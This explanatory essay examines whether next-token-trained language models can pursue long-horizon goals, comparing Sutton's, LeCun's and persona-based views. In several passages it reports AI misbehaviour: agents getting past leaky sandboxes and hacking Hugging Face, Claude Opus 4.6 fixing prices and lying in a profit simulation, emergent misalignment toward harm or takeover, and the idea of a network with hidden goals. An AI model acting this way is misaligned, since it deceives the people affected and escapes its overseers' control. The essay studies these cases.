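# Can language models trained on next-token prediction pursue long-horizon goals, and what architecture would that take?

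## What a language model does when it runs, and what pursuing a goal would mean

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Almost all current models use the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, and developers first train them only to predict how existing text continues. The same models now run as agents that repair software and operate websites for hours. People disagree about whether a text predictor can pursue a goal for that long or whether doing so takes something more, such as reinforcement learning, lasting memory, internal loops or a different design. Those who disagree are often thinking of different parts of the system and defining "goal" differently.

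### From text to one token

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and 28 layers.

The first operation, embedding, replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in that test model). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this vector as the sum of two others, one for the token and one for its position in the text, so "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce different sets of vectors.

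The vectors then go through the stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Each position computes three new vectors from its current one: a query, a key and a value. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, liken the key to a label and the value to the content behind it, while the query represents the kind of context the position needs. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the more of $j$'s value flows to $i$:

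$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one position add up to one. In "The trophy fell because it was loose", the query at "it" might match the key at "trophy" closely enough to give "trophy" a weight of 0.7, so most of the information reaching "it" would come from that word. The sums stop at $i$ because a mask blocks every later position, so no token's vector depends on text that follows it.

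The second part of a layer, the feedforward network, transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It typically holds about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to Tarasov and colleagues, but attention is the only operation that connects one token with another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. Both parts add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer $\ell$ as

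$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

All of this is one forward pass. It is feedforward, meaning that each layer takes its input from the one before it, so nothing computed late in the pass can return to an earlier layer. The number of layers is the same however difficult the text is, which limits how long a chain of dependent steps one pass can contain. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

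### Generation is a loop

A forward pass ends in a table of probabilities. To get text out of it, the surrounding software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The name for this is autoregressive generation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write $S_k$ for the text after $k$ rounds and $\mathcal{M}$ for the network together with the choice of token:

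$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". So the network contains no loop, but the process of generating text is one. Someone who calls a transformer feedforward and someone who calls it iterative may both be right.

Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating text to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A procedure that computes only one number per call can still reach 42, because the five earlier numbers are on the board and it doesn't need a record of how it got them.

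The text carries over from one pass to the next. In practice, the software also stores the keys and values of every past token, in every layer, in the KV cache. To produce the next token, the attention formula needs only the newest position's query, but it needs the keys and values of all positions. Those of earlier positions do not change, so the cache saves the network from recomputing them for each new token.

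Levy and colleagues say the cache does not count as memory beyond the text, since the network could rebuild all of it from the tokens, which they call the sole carrier of state. That is correct, but the network can still use an intermediate result across many tokens without that result ever appearing in the text. For example, layer 19's output at the fiftieth token feeds the cached keys and values that layer 20 uses at the fifty-first.

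A result from layer 20 cannot move back down the stack, so it can influence layer 3 of the next pass only through the choice of token. *T^2MLR* (2026) proposes a modified transformer with a direct path that carries a vector from the middle layers at one step into an earlier layer at the next. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) similarly distinguishes recurrent networks, which pass their hidden state to the next step, from autoregressive ones, which pass on the token. The standard loop also drops the output of the last layer and the probabilities of the tokens it did not choose. If "cats" had a probability of 0.4 and "cars" 0.3, and the draw produced "cats", the new input contains "cats" but no record that "cars" was almost as likely.

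### What next-token training measures

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Next-token training adjusts the weights to make this product large for text that people have actually written. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

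Take a text of three tokens, "dogs chase cats". Suppose the model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.001 as an opening word, "chase" 0.05 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.4 after "dogs chase". The loss is 6.91 + 3.00 + 0.92, or about 10.8. If adjusting the weights raises the probability of "cats" to 0.8, the loss falls by 0.69.

Two features of this formula matter for the dispute about goals. At every position the model gets the actual preceding text, so during this training it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The loss also has no term for a text's effects on the world, so a sentence from a successful business plan counts the same as one from a failed plan.

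Before deploying a model, however, developers usually follow next-token prediction with further training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly; and reasoning training, which rewards solving difficult problems. A commercial model's behavior is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone produces.

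### What would count as pursuing a goal

"Goal" can mean a conscious intention, a structure inside a system, or a pattern in what the system does. Only the last is easy to test, so a workable definition is that a system pursues a goal if it brings about the same kind of outcome over many steps, from varied starting points and despite obstacles. An agent assigned to make a failing software test pass meets this definition if it succeeds with many different bugs and finds another way to proceed when a download fails. Replaying one fixed series of commands would not qualify, even if it worked once.

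The idea is older than language models. In *Mind Everywhere*, a study of goal-directedness in biology, Levin and Resnik (2026) treat persistence (continuing despite difficulties) and plasticity (reaching the goal from different starting points) as the minimum for any degree of intelligence. Their standard includes a thermostat but excludes a lump of granite. The essay *The ground of optimization* gives a similar definition in terms of physical systems that move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, even when disturbed on the way. Its example is a team of builders with a blueprint. If someone removes some walls overnight, the team puts them back and still finishes the house.

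A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes that test, but the definition is still useful because the essay treats goal pursuit as a matter of degree. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, whereas a capable robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The useful question about an AI system is therefore how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and for how long.

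The same essay classifies a feedforward network that recognises faces as an AI system but not an optimizing one. By the same reasoning, a single forward pass of a language model cannot pursue a goal in the behavioural sense, because it maps an input to an output with no later step at which to correct anything. Any goal pursuit in this sense would have to come from the loop that runs the model repeatedly.

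Some critics think behavioural definitions of goal pursuit are too broad. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Since nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, a measure that compares its behaviour with the best possible behaviour would count even random wandering as pursuing cheese. Requiring the outcome to occur avoids this problem, but then a system that tries and fails looks the same as one that never tried. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by using subtasks to estimate a model's abilities, then measuring how fully the model uses them in a larger task that requires several at once. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not make full use of their abilities.

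Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested goal-directedness almost directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids measured from 7×7 to 15×15 and ranged from open floor to mazes. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

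When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Perhaps the model learned this habit from text, where a key in a puzzle nearly always matters. It still meets the behavioural definition on a small scale. The evidence is limited because the tests with a key allowed at most 30 moves, the whole map was in view throughout, and the goal came from the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, so its training went beyond prediction.

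### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three properties that discussions of "long-horizon" AI tend to confuse. A task's horizon is the number of dependent decisions or actions between start and completion, whoever performs them. A model's context length is the number of tokens that a single forward pass can take in, and the maximum is the context window. The system as a whole has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one, whether in the text, in an outside store or in the weights.

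Long tasks, large context windows and long-term memory can each occur without the others. An agent with a short context window can complete a thousand-step task if its software keeps condensing the history, though this may lose a detail the agent needs. A model with a very large window has no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing. A chatbot that stores its user's dietary preferences has long-term memory even if it is never used for a long task. So a system with a larger context window may still fail to stick to a goal, and one that forgets everything between sessions may still be able to pursue a goal within a session.

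A fourth term, time horizon, sounds like the first but measures the system's performance. It is the length of the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need.

### The model, the agent and the word "can"

The software that does the condensing is not part of the neural network. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the relation as an equation: an agentic model is a language model plus a harness. The harness, or scaffold, is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, runs the model in a loop, executes the tool calls in its output and keeps track of state. An agent, in this usage, is the two together. (Chen and colleagues use "agent" more narrowly, for the model and its prompting without the scaffold.)

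Whether a language model can do something may depend on whether we mean the transformer alone or the whole system. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a deployed system as a fixed transformer, a rule for choosing tokens and a context manager, which selects the text that goes into the window once the full history no longer fits. They hold the transformer fixed and vary the manager. If the manager keeps replacing old text with a summary, the system has a constant amount of working space, however long the input. If it instead appends each new token to the end of a queue and slides the window along, the working space grows in proportion to the input. If it can run Python programs, the complete system can compute anything computable, whatever transformer it uses, so it would be odd to credit the transformer with that ability.

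"Can" needs the same care, because the claim that a next-token predictor has the capacity for long-horizon goals covers three separate questions.

Whether some setting of the weights would let a language model pursue a long-horizon goal is a mathematical question. Theorists such as Kolaitis and Sengupta study which problems a transformer of a given size could solve with suitable weights. Cui and colleagues warn that many of the results that credit transformers with the most ability let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input, and so describe a family of ever larger models rather than any one model a company could deploy.

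A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them, just as a winning chess strategy can exist without any player having learned it. Whether training finds them may differ between next-token prediction and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

Experiments like the grid test are direct evidence about whether existing systems pursue goals, and so is the record of agents on real work. But those agents combine prediction, later training and a scaffold, so their successes show that the combination works, not which part is responsible.

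## The view that a text predictor has no goals

Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in AI, think that any goal pursuit in such a combination comes from something other than text prediction. Sutton won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found reinforcement learning. LeCun shared one in 2018 for work on neural networks, and left Meta in November 2025 to build an alternative to language models at his company, AMI Labs.

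Sutton argues that prediction gives a system nothing to aim at, while LeCun argues that a language model picks actions without working out where they would lead. They also disagree about the remedy. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) tells researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, Sutton's life's work, in favour of planning, and to use reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan turns out differently from what the system predicted.

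### Sutton: without a goal there is no right answer

Sutton made his case at length in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton calls something without goals "just a behaving system", even if it does complicated things.

Patel replied that a language model does have a goal, which is next-token prediction. Sutton rejected this because he thinks a goal has to concern changes in the world, and predicting a token doesn't affect which token comes next. His point about prediction is accurate for next-token training, since the text already exists.

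In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can try an action and find out whether it was right. A system trained by imitation has only a record of what a person did in some situation, and the next-token loss does not depend on how that action turned out.

Sutton argues that the loss defines a right answer, the token that actually came next, only during training. A model in conversation has no finished text to compare its output with and receives no signal about which reply was right. He adds that animals never learn from data that supplies the right answer, since nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes. Patel counters with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that Arctic hunters could not work out from scratch how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agrees but considers copying a small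 addition to learning by trial and error. Even if he is right about animals, a machine might acquire its abilities in a different order.

Sutton also uses reward to explain goals that take years, such as Patel's example of a start-up that might pay off once in a decade. His answer is a value function, a learned estimate of how things will eventually turn out. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. Pure imitation has no final outcome for a value function to estimate.

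Patel's main proposal was to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Imitation would give a model reasonable first attempts, some of which would succeed, and reinforcement learning would build on those. Sutton objected that prior knowledge has to be about some truth, and that without a goal there is no such truth.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Once someone adds a reward, there is a fact about which actions earn it, and a network trained on a million bug fixes may already contain a good deal of information about which actions those are. Later in the interview, Sutton gave a different reason. He said that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that researchers who do it get attached to the approach and lose to methods that make better use of computation. This is a prediction about which research programme will win, and it does not show that a system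 that starts from human knowledge would lack goals.

Sutton also denies that language models have a model of the world. He says they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they do not adjust when something unexpected occurs. Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem often recognises that its approach is failing and starts again. But Sutton uses "adjust" to mean a change in the weights, and new text in the context can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, acknowledges in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that more context changes a model's state, but says the model is not learning.

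Sutton also distinguishes too sharply between what people say and what happens. Next-token training covers every token in a text, so a model trained on the record of a programming session learns to predict the computer's output as well as the programmer's commands.

### LeCun: reacting without planning

LeCun's complaint is about how a system chooses what to do. A reactive system computes its action directly from the current state, $a = \pi(s)$. The agent that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed has two further parts: a world model $f$, which predicts the state that would follow an action, and a cost $C$, which is low for states that satisfy the goal. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost,

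$$(a_1^*, \ldots, a_T^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_{t+1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

and carries out the first action or the first few. Take an agent whose task is to free up space on a disk. If it is reactive, it issues whatever command usually follows such a request. If it plans, it predicts the effect of deleting each folder and rejects the deletion that would break a program.

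LeCun uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms System 1, for fast, instinctive thought, and System 2, for slow deliberation. His slides for a lecture at Brown put agents based on language models in System 1, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". In the lecture itself, he said slightly more cautiously that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of what they do, as Brown University (2026) reported.

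*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) argues that most current systems "cannot reason or plan" because they perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The number is constant for a single forward pass, but not for the loop that generates text, in which a longer answer takes more steps. LeCun also argues that small errors accumulate until long outputs fail.

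Another reason is that text leaves out most of the physical world. The Brown slides estimate that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1×10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, against 0.9×10¹⁴ bytes of training text for a language model. Two years earlier, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) estimated that the child had taken in 50 times as much data as the model. Between the two estimates, training sets grew, and LeCun lowered his figure for each fibre of the optic nerve from ten bytes a second to one. An estimate that changes this much is weak evidence. The lack of physical data also matters more for robots than for agents that edit code, since those agents can read the results of their edits as text.

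The claim about search holds up better, at least as LeCun words it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026): "There's no search in a pure LLM." He grants that some systems search by having a language model produce many candidate answers and a second network pick the best, but says that these are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a reasonable use of the term, but it limits the claim to a bare network producing one answer, whereas the agents people use have a scaffold and further training.

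Search does not always need a second network either. The model in Patel's maths example tries an approach in its chain of thought, drops it when it fails and tries another. This is a loose kind of search over consequences, so the claim of "no reasoning" in LeCun's slides is too strong. It still falls short of the minimisation he has in mind, because the model's predictions may be inaccurate and it may not choose the best option.

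### The training task and the trained system

Sutton infers what a network contains from the task it was trained on when he concludes that models trained to mimic people have no model of the world. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this kind of inference confuses two levels. His essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is aimed at people who dismiss AI as a "stochastic parrot", but its argument also applies to Sutton's inference.

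"Next-token predictor" describes what training rewarded a network for, but doesn't specify how the network does it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is thinking about neither, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. Alexander draws a closer comparison with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. Even if the theory is right, people do more than predict sensations.

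His example is an Anthropic study of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network must track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected length of the line by rotating such curves. So training on prediction had produced a mechanism for comparing quantities, which is very different from a table of which token tends to follow which.

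That is enough to show that "trained only to predict" does not imply "does nothing but predict". It does not show that the network has goals, since counting characters is not pursuing an outcome. The comparison with evolution is also weakest here. Evolution favoured animals according to what their behaviour brought about, so a brain that reliably got its owner fed had an advantage. The next-token loss does not directly favour networks according to what their outputs bring about. If prediction does produce goals, it probably does so indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had goals and a good predictor has to take them into account.

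### What remains after training on rewards

Most commercial models have also had training that rewards results. Some of the sceptics' claims are only about next-token training and don't apply to these models, while others are about the network or the way people run it.

| Claim | What it describes | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a token changes nothing in the world | Next-token training | Lapses: reward depends on the model's own output |
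| Imitation sets no standard of right and wrong | Next-token training | Lapses wherever a program or a person can judge the result |
| The model predicts what people say, not what happens | The trained network | Open, and a matter for experiment |
| The weights stay fixed during use | The deployed network | Still true of most models |
| The amount of computation is constant | One forward pass | Still true of a pass, but not of a chain of thought |
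| There is no search over consequences | The network and its software | Depends on the training and the scaffold |

Sutton came close to accepting the first two entries in the last column. Patel suggested to him that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting maths problems right. Sutton replied that maths is different because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience. But he said that maths systems "can have a goal to find the proof". This is a large concession, because it means that a system which starts out as a text predictor can still have a goal later, provided that its training includes a result to aim at. Much of programming is similar, since a computer can run the code and check it.

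Sutton's strongest remaining argument is that a language model's weights are fixed, but this bears more on learning than on goals. He admires AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, for patiently sacrificing pieces to gain a long-term advantage. AlphaZero's weights are also fixed during a match, yet it plays to win. It does search through possible moves, using rules that determine the result of each one, so the example counters Sutton's argument but not LeCun's. Sutton believes that goals in a less predictable world also require continual learning, but whether they do is a question about architecture.

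### Their positions in 2026

Neither man has withdrawn his main claim. In January LeCun told the *New York Times* that language models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do, as quoted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). In July he was still calling them useful but no route to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). On 12 October he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

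LeCun's list of exceptions has grown, however. In his 2024 slides, he listed maths and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines among the things language models are not good for. He opens his 2026 slides by asking why AI can write code and win the Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table. In Seoul, he said this was because code and maths consist of predictable sequences and most of the world does not. He may be right, but he was wrong about maths in 2024, and his current view of what these models can and cannot do could change again.

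Sutton has changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. On the Sequoia Capital podcast he still calls having a goal a central part of intelligence, but his main complaint is that a model's weights don't change once it is in use. He describes language models as an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. In 2025 he had said they were starting in the wrong place. Javed now says that pretraining is fine and that the big disagreement is over what happens afterwards.

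In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun discussed a series of incidents with rogue agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but an agent that sticks to its assigned task and gets past barriers on the way comes close to meeting the behavioural definition of goal pursuit, regardless of who chose the goal.

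## The view that the goals belong to the characters a model writes

Some researchers agree with Sutton that predicting text gives a network no goal of its own, but think the characters in the text have goals, because a network that predicts people well can also produce their behaviour. On this view, the network itself is neutral and can continue the words of a doctor or a poisoner equally well.

### Guessing what the writer wants

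*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes text as the result of a causal chain in which a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate, and produces words to carry it out. The training data contain only the words. But the next words depend on what the writer believes and wants, so a network that can estimate this from the text so far will predict them better than one that can't.

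If $g$ stands for a goal that the writer or a character might have, the best prediction is a weighted average over possible goals:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \sum_g p(g \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid g, x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

The first factor is how likely each goal is, given the text so far. The second is how likely someone with that goal would be to continue with a particular token.

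Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The buyer asked about the noise from the gearbox, and Ray said", and that an honest Ray would admit the fault 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10%. If the story opens with "Ray had to get rid of the car by Friday", he might be 80% likely to be dishonest, and the probability of an admission is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. If it opens with "Ray's customers had trusted him for thirty years", he might be 95% likely to be honest, and the probability rises to 86%. The model's weights and the sentence it is completing are the same in both cases, but the opening changes which goal Ray is likely to have.

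The same arithmetic explains how a goal can last. If the model samples a lie for Ray under the first opening, the lie becomes part of the input, and the probability that he is dishonest rises from 80% to 97%. He will then probably lie about the mileage too. The network doesn't need to store Ray's goal separately, because it can infer the goal again from the text on each pass.

These percentages are invented, but Andreas got GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to switch in a similar way. In his prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. In a version where Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then explained the mistake. This is suggestive at best, since the prompt selected a belief rather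 than a goal, and OpenAI had already trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

For a cleaner test, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small recurrent network to predict 10,000 of their articles, none labelled by author. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. So prediction alone had taught it to infer the type of author and use that inference. But these authors had no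 goals, and listing statements is much simpler than pursuing a goal.

The evidence on goals in larger models is harder to interpret. Andreas cites results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. But the professor prompt also included truthful sample answers, so it is unclear how much the professor's stated wish to be truthful contributed.

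Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more recent example in *The Persona Selection Model*. They had the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained only on next-token prediction, complete a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. To write this, the network has to connect what David wants with an action that would get it for him.

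### The simulator and its characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, borrow two terms from the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022 online essay popularized this view. They call the base network and the loop that samples from it a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. They argue that a simulacrum can appear to have goals if the role-play is convincing, but that the simulator has no goals, not even simulated ones. Because "it is role-play all the way down", they conclude, users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have not exposed what it secretly wants.

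Next-token training gives little reason to think that the simulator itself has the goal of predicting well. A system with that goal would have a reason to steer its stories towards repetitive text, which is easy to predict. But the text already exists in next-token training, so steering could not lower the loss. Sutton's argument relies on the same fact, and neither argument holds once developers reward the network for what it writes.

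Characters also hold their goals less firmly than ordinary agents do. Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of 20 questions. A person chooses an object at the start, while a chatbot only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits. In the same way, many versions of a character remain possible at any point, and each new sentence rules some out. For example, Ray could turn honest in chapter nine if the story seems to be heading for a redemption.

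This weakness, which seems serious for a system that has to stick to a goal for days, is easy to fix in the game. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, the chatbot can record its object in a monologue that the user doesn't see. A written goal can keep a character consistent in the same way, for as long as it stays in the context window.

### The assistant as a selected character

Commercial chatbots do not start each conversation with a random character. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that next-token training teaches a network to play many personas, and that post-training, the stage after it, selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others.

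Their version makes the testable prediction that training the Assistant on a response should make it more like the sort of person who would respond that way in general, because each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. This fits an odd result called emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The effect went away when researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but someone who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious, which isn't true of someone just following instructions. This difference is hard to explain if training only instils separate habits.

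Studies of networks' internal activity also provide evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found that the internal feature with the most control over emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. When Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B was given the role of an accountant and asked if it was a language model, it normally replied that it was, and that it was not an accountant. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end of this direction, it often took on a human identity. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

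Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be one-sided. If the features a network keeps from next-token training are easier to interpret than the ones it learns later, researchers would mostly find features that support the theory.

If the theory is right, a deployed agent's goals are those of the Assistant character, including any it adopts from a prompt. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profit. It fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations, much as a ruthless businessman in a novel might.

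### Whether the network has goals of its own

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own, even after post-training. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an H. P. Lovecraft monster that has become an internet joke about AI. In this view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that is useful.

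A third possibility, the "router", is less dramatic and perhaps more plausible. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole reliably holds the user's attention, even though none of the personas has that goal. Even a careful study of the Assistant's character would not reveal it.

One experiment in their essay uses a coin flip. In a prompt written in the user's voice, heads leads to a dice problem and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The prompt stops just before the result. A pure predictor should give each side about 50%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model stayed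 close to even.

So post-training had changed the network's predictions even outside the Assistant's own lines, and the trained network is no longer a neutral simulator. The network may have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may affect everything it writes, or it may have learned that stories tend to go the way the Assistant would like. In any case, a bias in one word is very different from pursuing an outcome over many steps. Without the usual chat formatting, these models mostly still behave like base models. For example, when given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming file and filled in the rest.

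Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that goals will stay with the personas. Post-training may teach a network little that is fundamentally new, and adapting a persona is easier than building a goal-directed mechanism from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many kinds of animal. But they point out that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from random weights, with no human characters to draw on. Enough of it might also build a goal-directed mechanism inside a language model. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short summary of the essay, notes that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that the company expects it to keep growing. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their theory was no less useful that year.

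### When the character is always the same

If post-training builds one character into the weights and that character appears in every conversation, it may be pointless to insist that the network is only playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues limited their claim to base models and said that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down after further training.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (Kulveit, 2026) describes a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers said that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey replied that the same network can complete a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth, and that it would be odd to say the network realizes Kennedy.

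Kulveit thinks the Kennedy and Assistant characters differ because only the Assistant's expectations match what the model encounters. A Kennedy who tries to phone his wife will find that he can't, and may notice that he knows every common programming language. The Assistant expects users, Python interpreters and memory files, and finds them. Training in which a model acts and sees the results should therefore favour the Assistant. Kulveit suspects that a model told it was Kennedy, and then trained on many coding problems, would stop modelling itself as a 1960s president. This is a sensible guess, but his essay reports no such experiment.

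Chalmers is more cautious in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He describes "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", which belong to a particular conversation and its memory, not to the network or the hardware. This account fits an agent whose goal comes from a prompt and ends with the session.

The practical difference between having a goal and always playing a character who has it should appear when something makes the model drop the character. Marks and colleagues report that research on the assistant axis found that a model can drift from its usual persona in some situations, such as emotional conversations. A chess program, by contrast, keeps trying to win even if its opponent is upset. The distinction matters less as the Assistant character becomes harder to dislodge.

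The distinction between a model and the character it plays matters little to the people its actions affect. Shanahan and colleagues write that if a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending real money, it is little comfort that the chatbot was only playing a swindler. Anyone who defines wanting by behaviour would drop the distinction altogether. It is still useful for prediction, because a change of context that would not affect an ordinary agent's goal might replace a character's goal entirely.

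### Predicting a planner

Predicting an agent can also be harder than it sounds. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and writes "15,251 = 101 × 151". A network that has to predict what follows the equals sign must factor 15,251, which is harder than multiplying the two primes. Likewise, to predict a chess champion's moves reliably, a network needs some way of finding moves that good. Training on prediction can therefore reward the same calculations that an agent would use to plan.

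This undermines the idea that a simulated planner must be a fake one, but it doesn't show that the network has goals of its own. A network that predicts both players in a chess game has to find good moves for White and then good moves for Black. It would be able to plan without having a lasting preference about who wins, which matches the simulator view.

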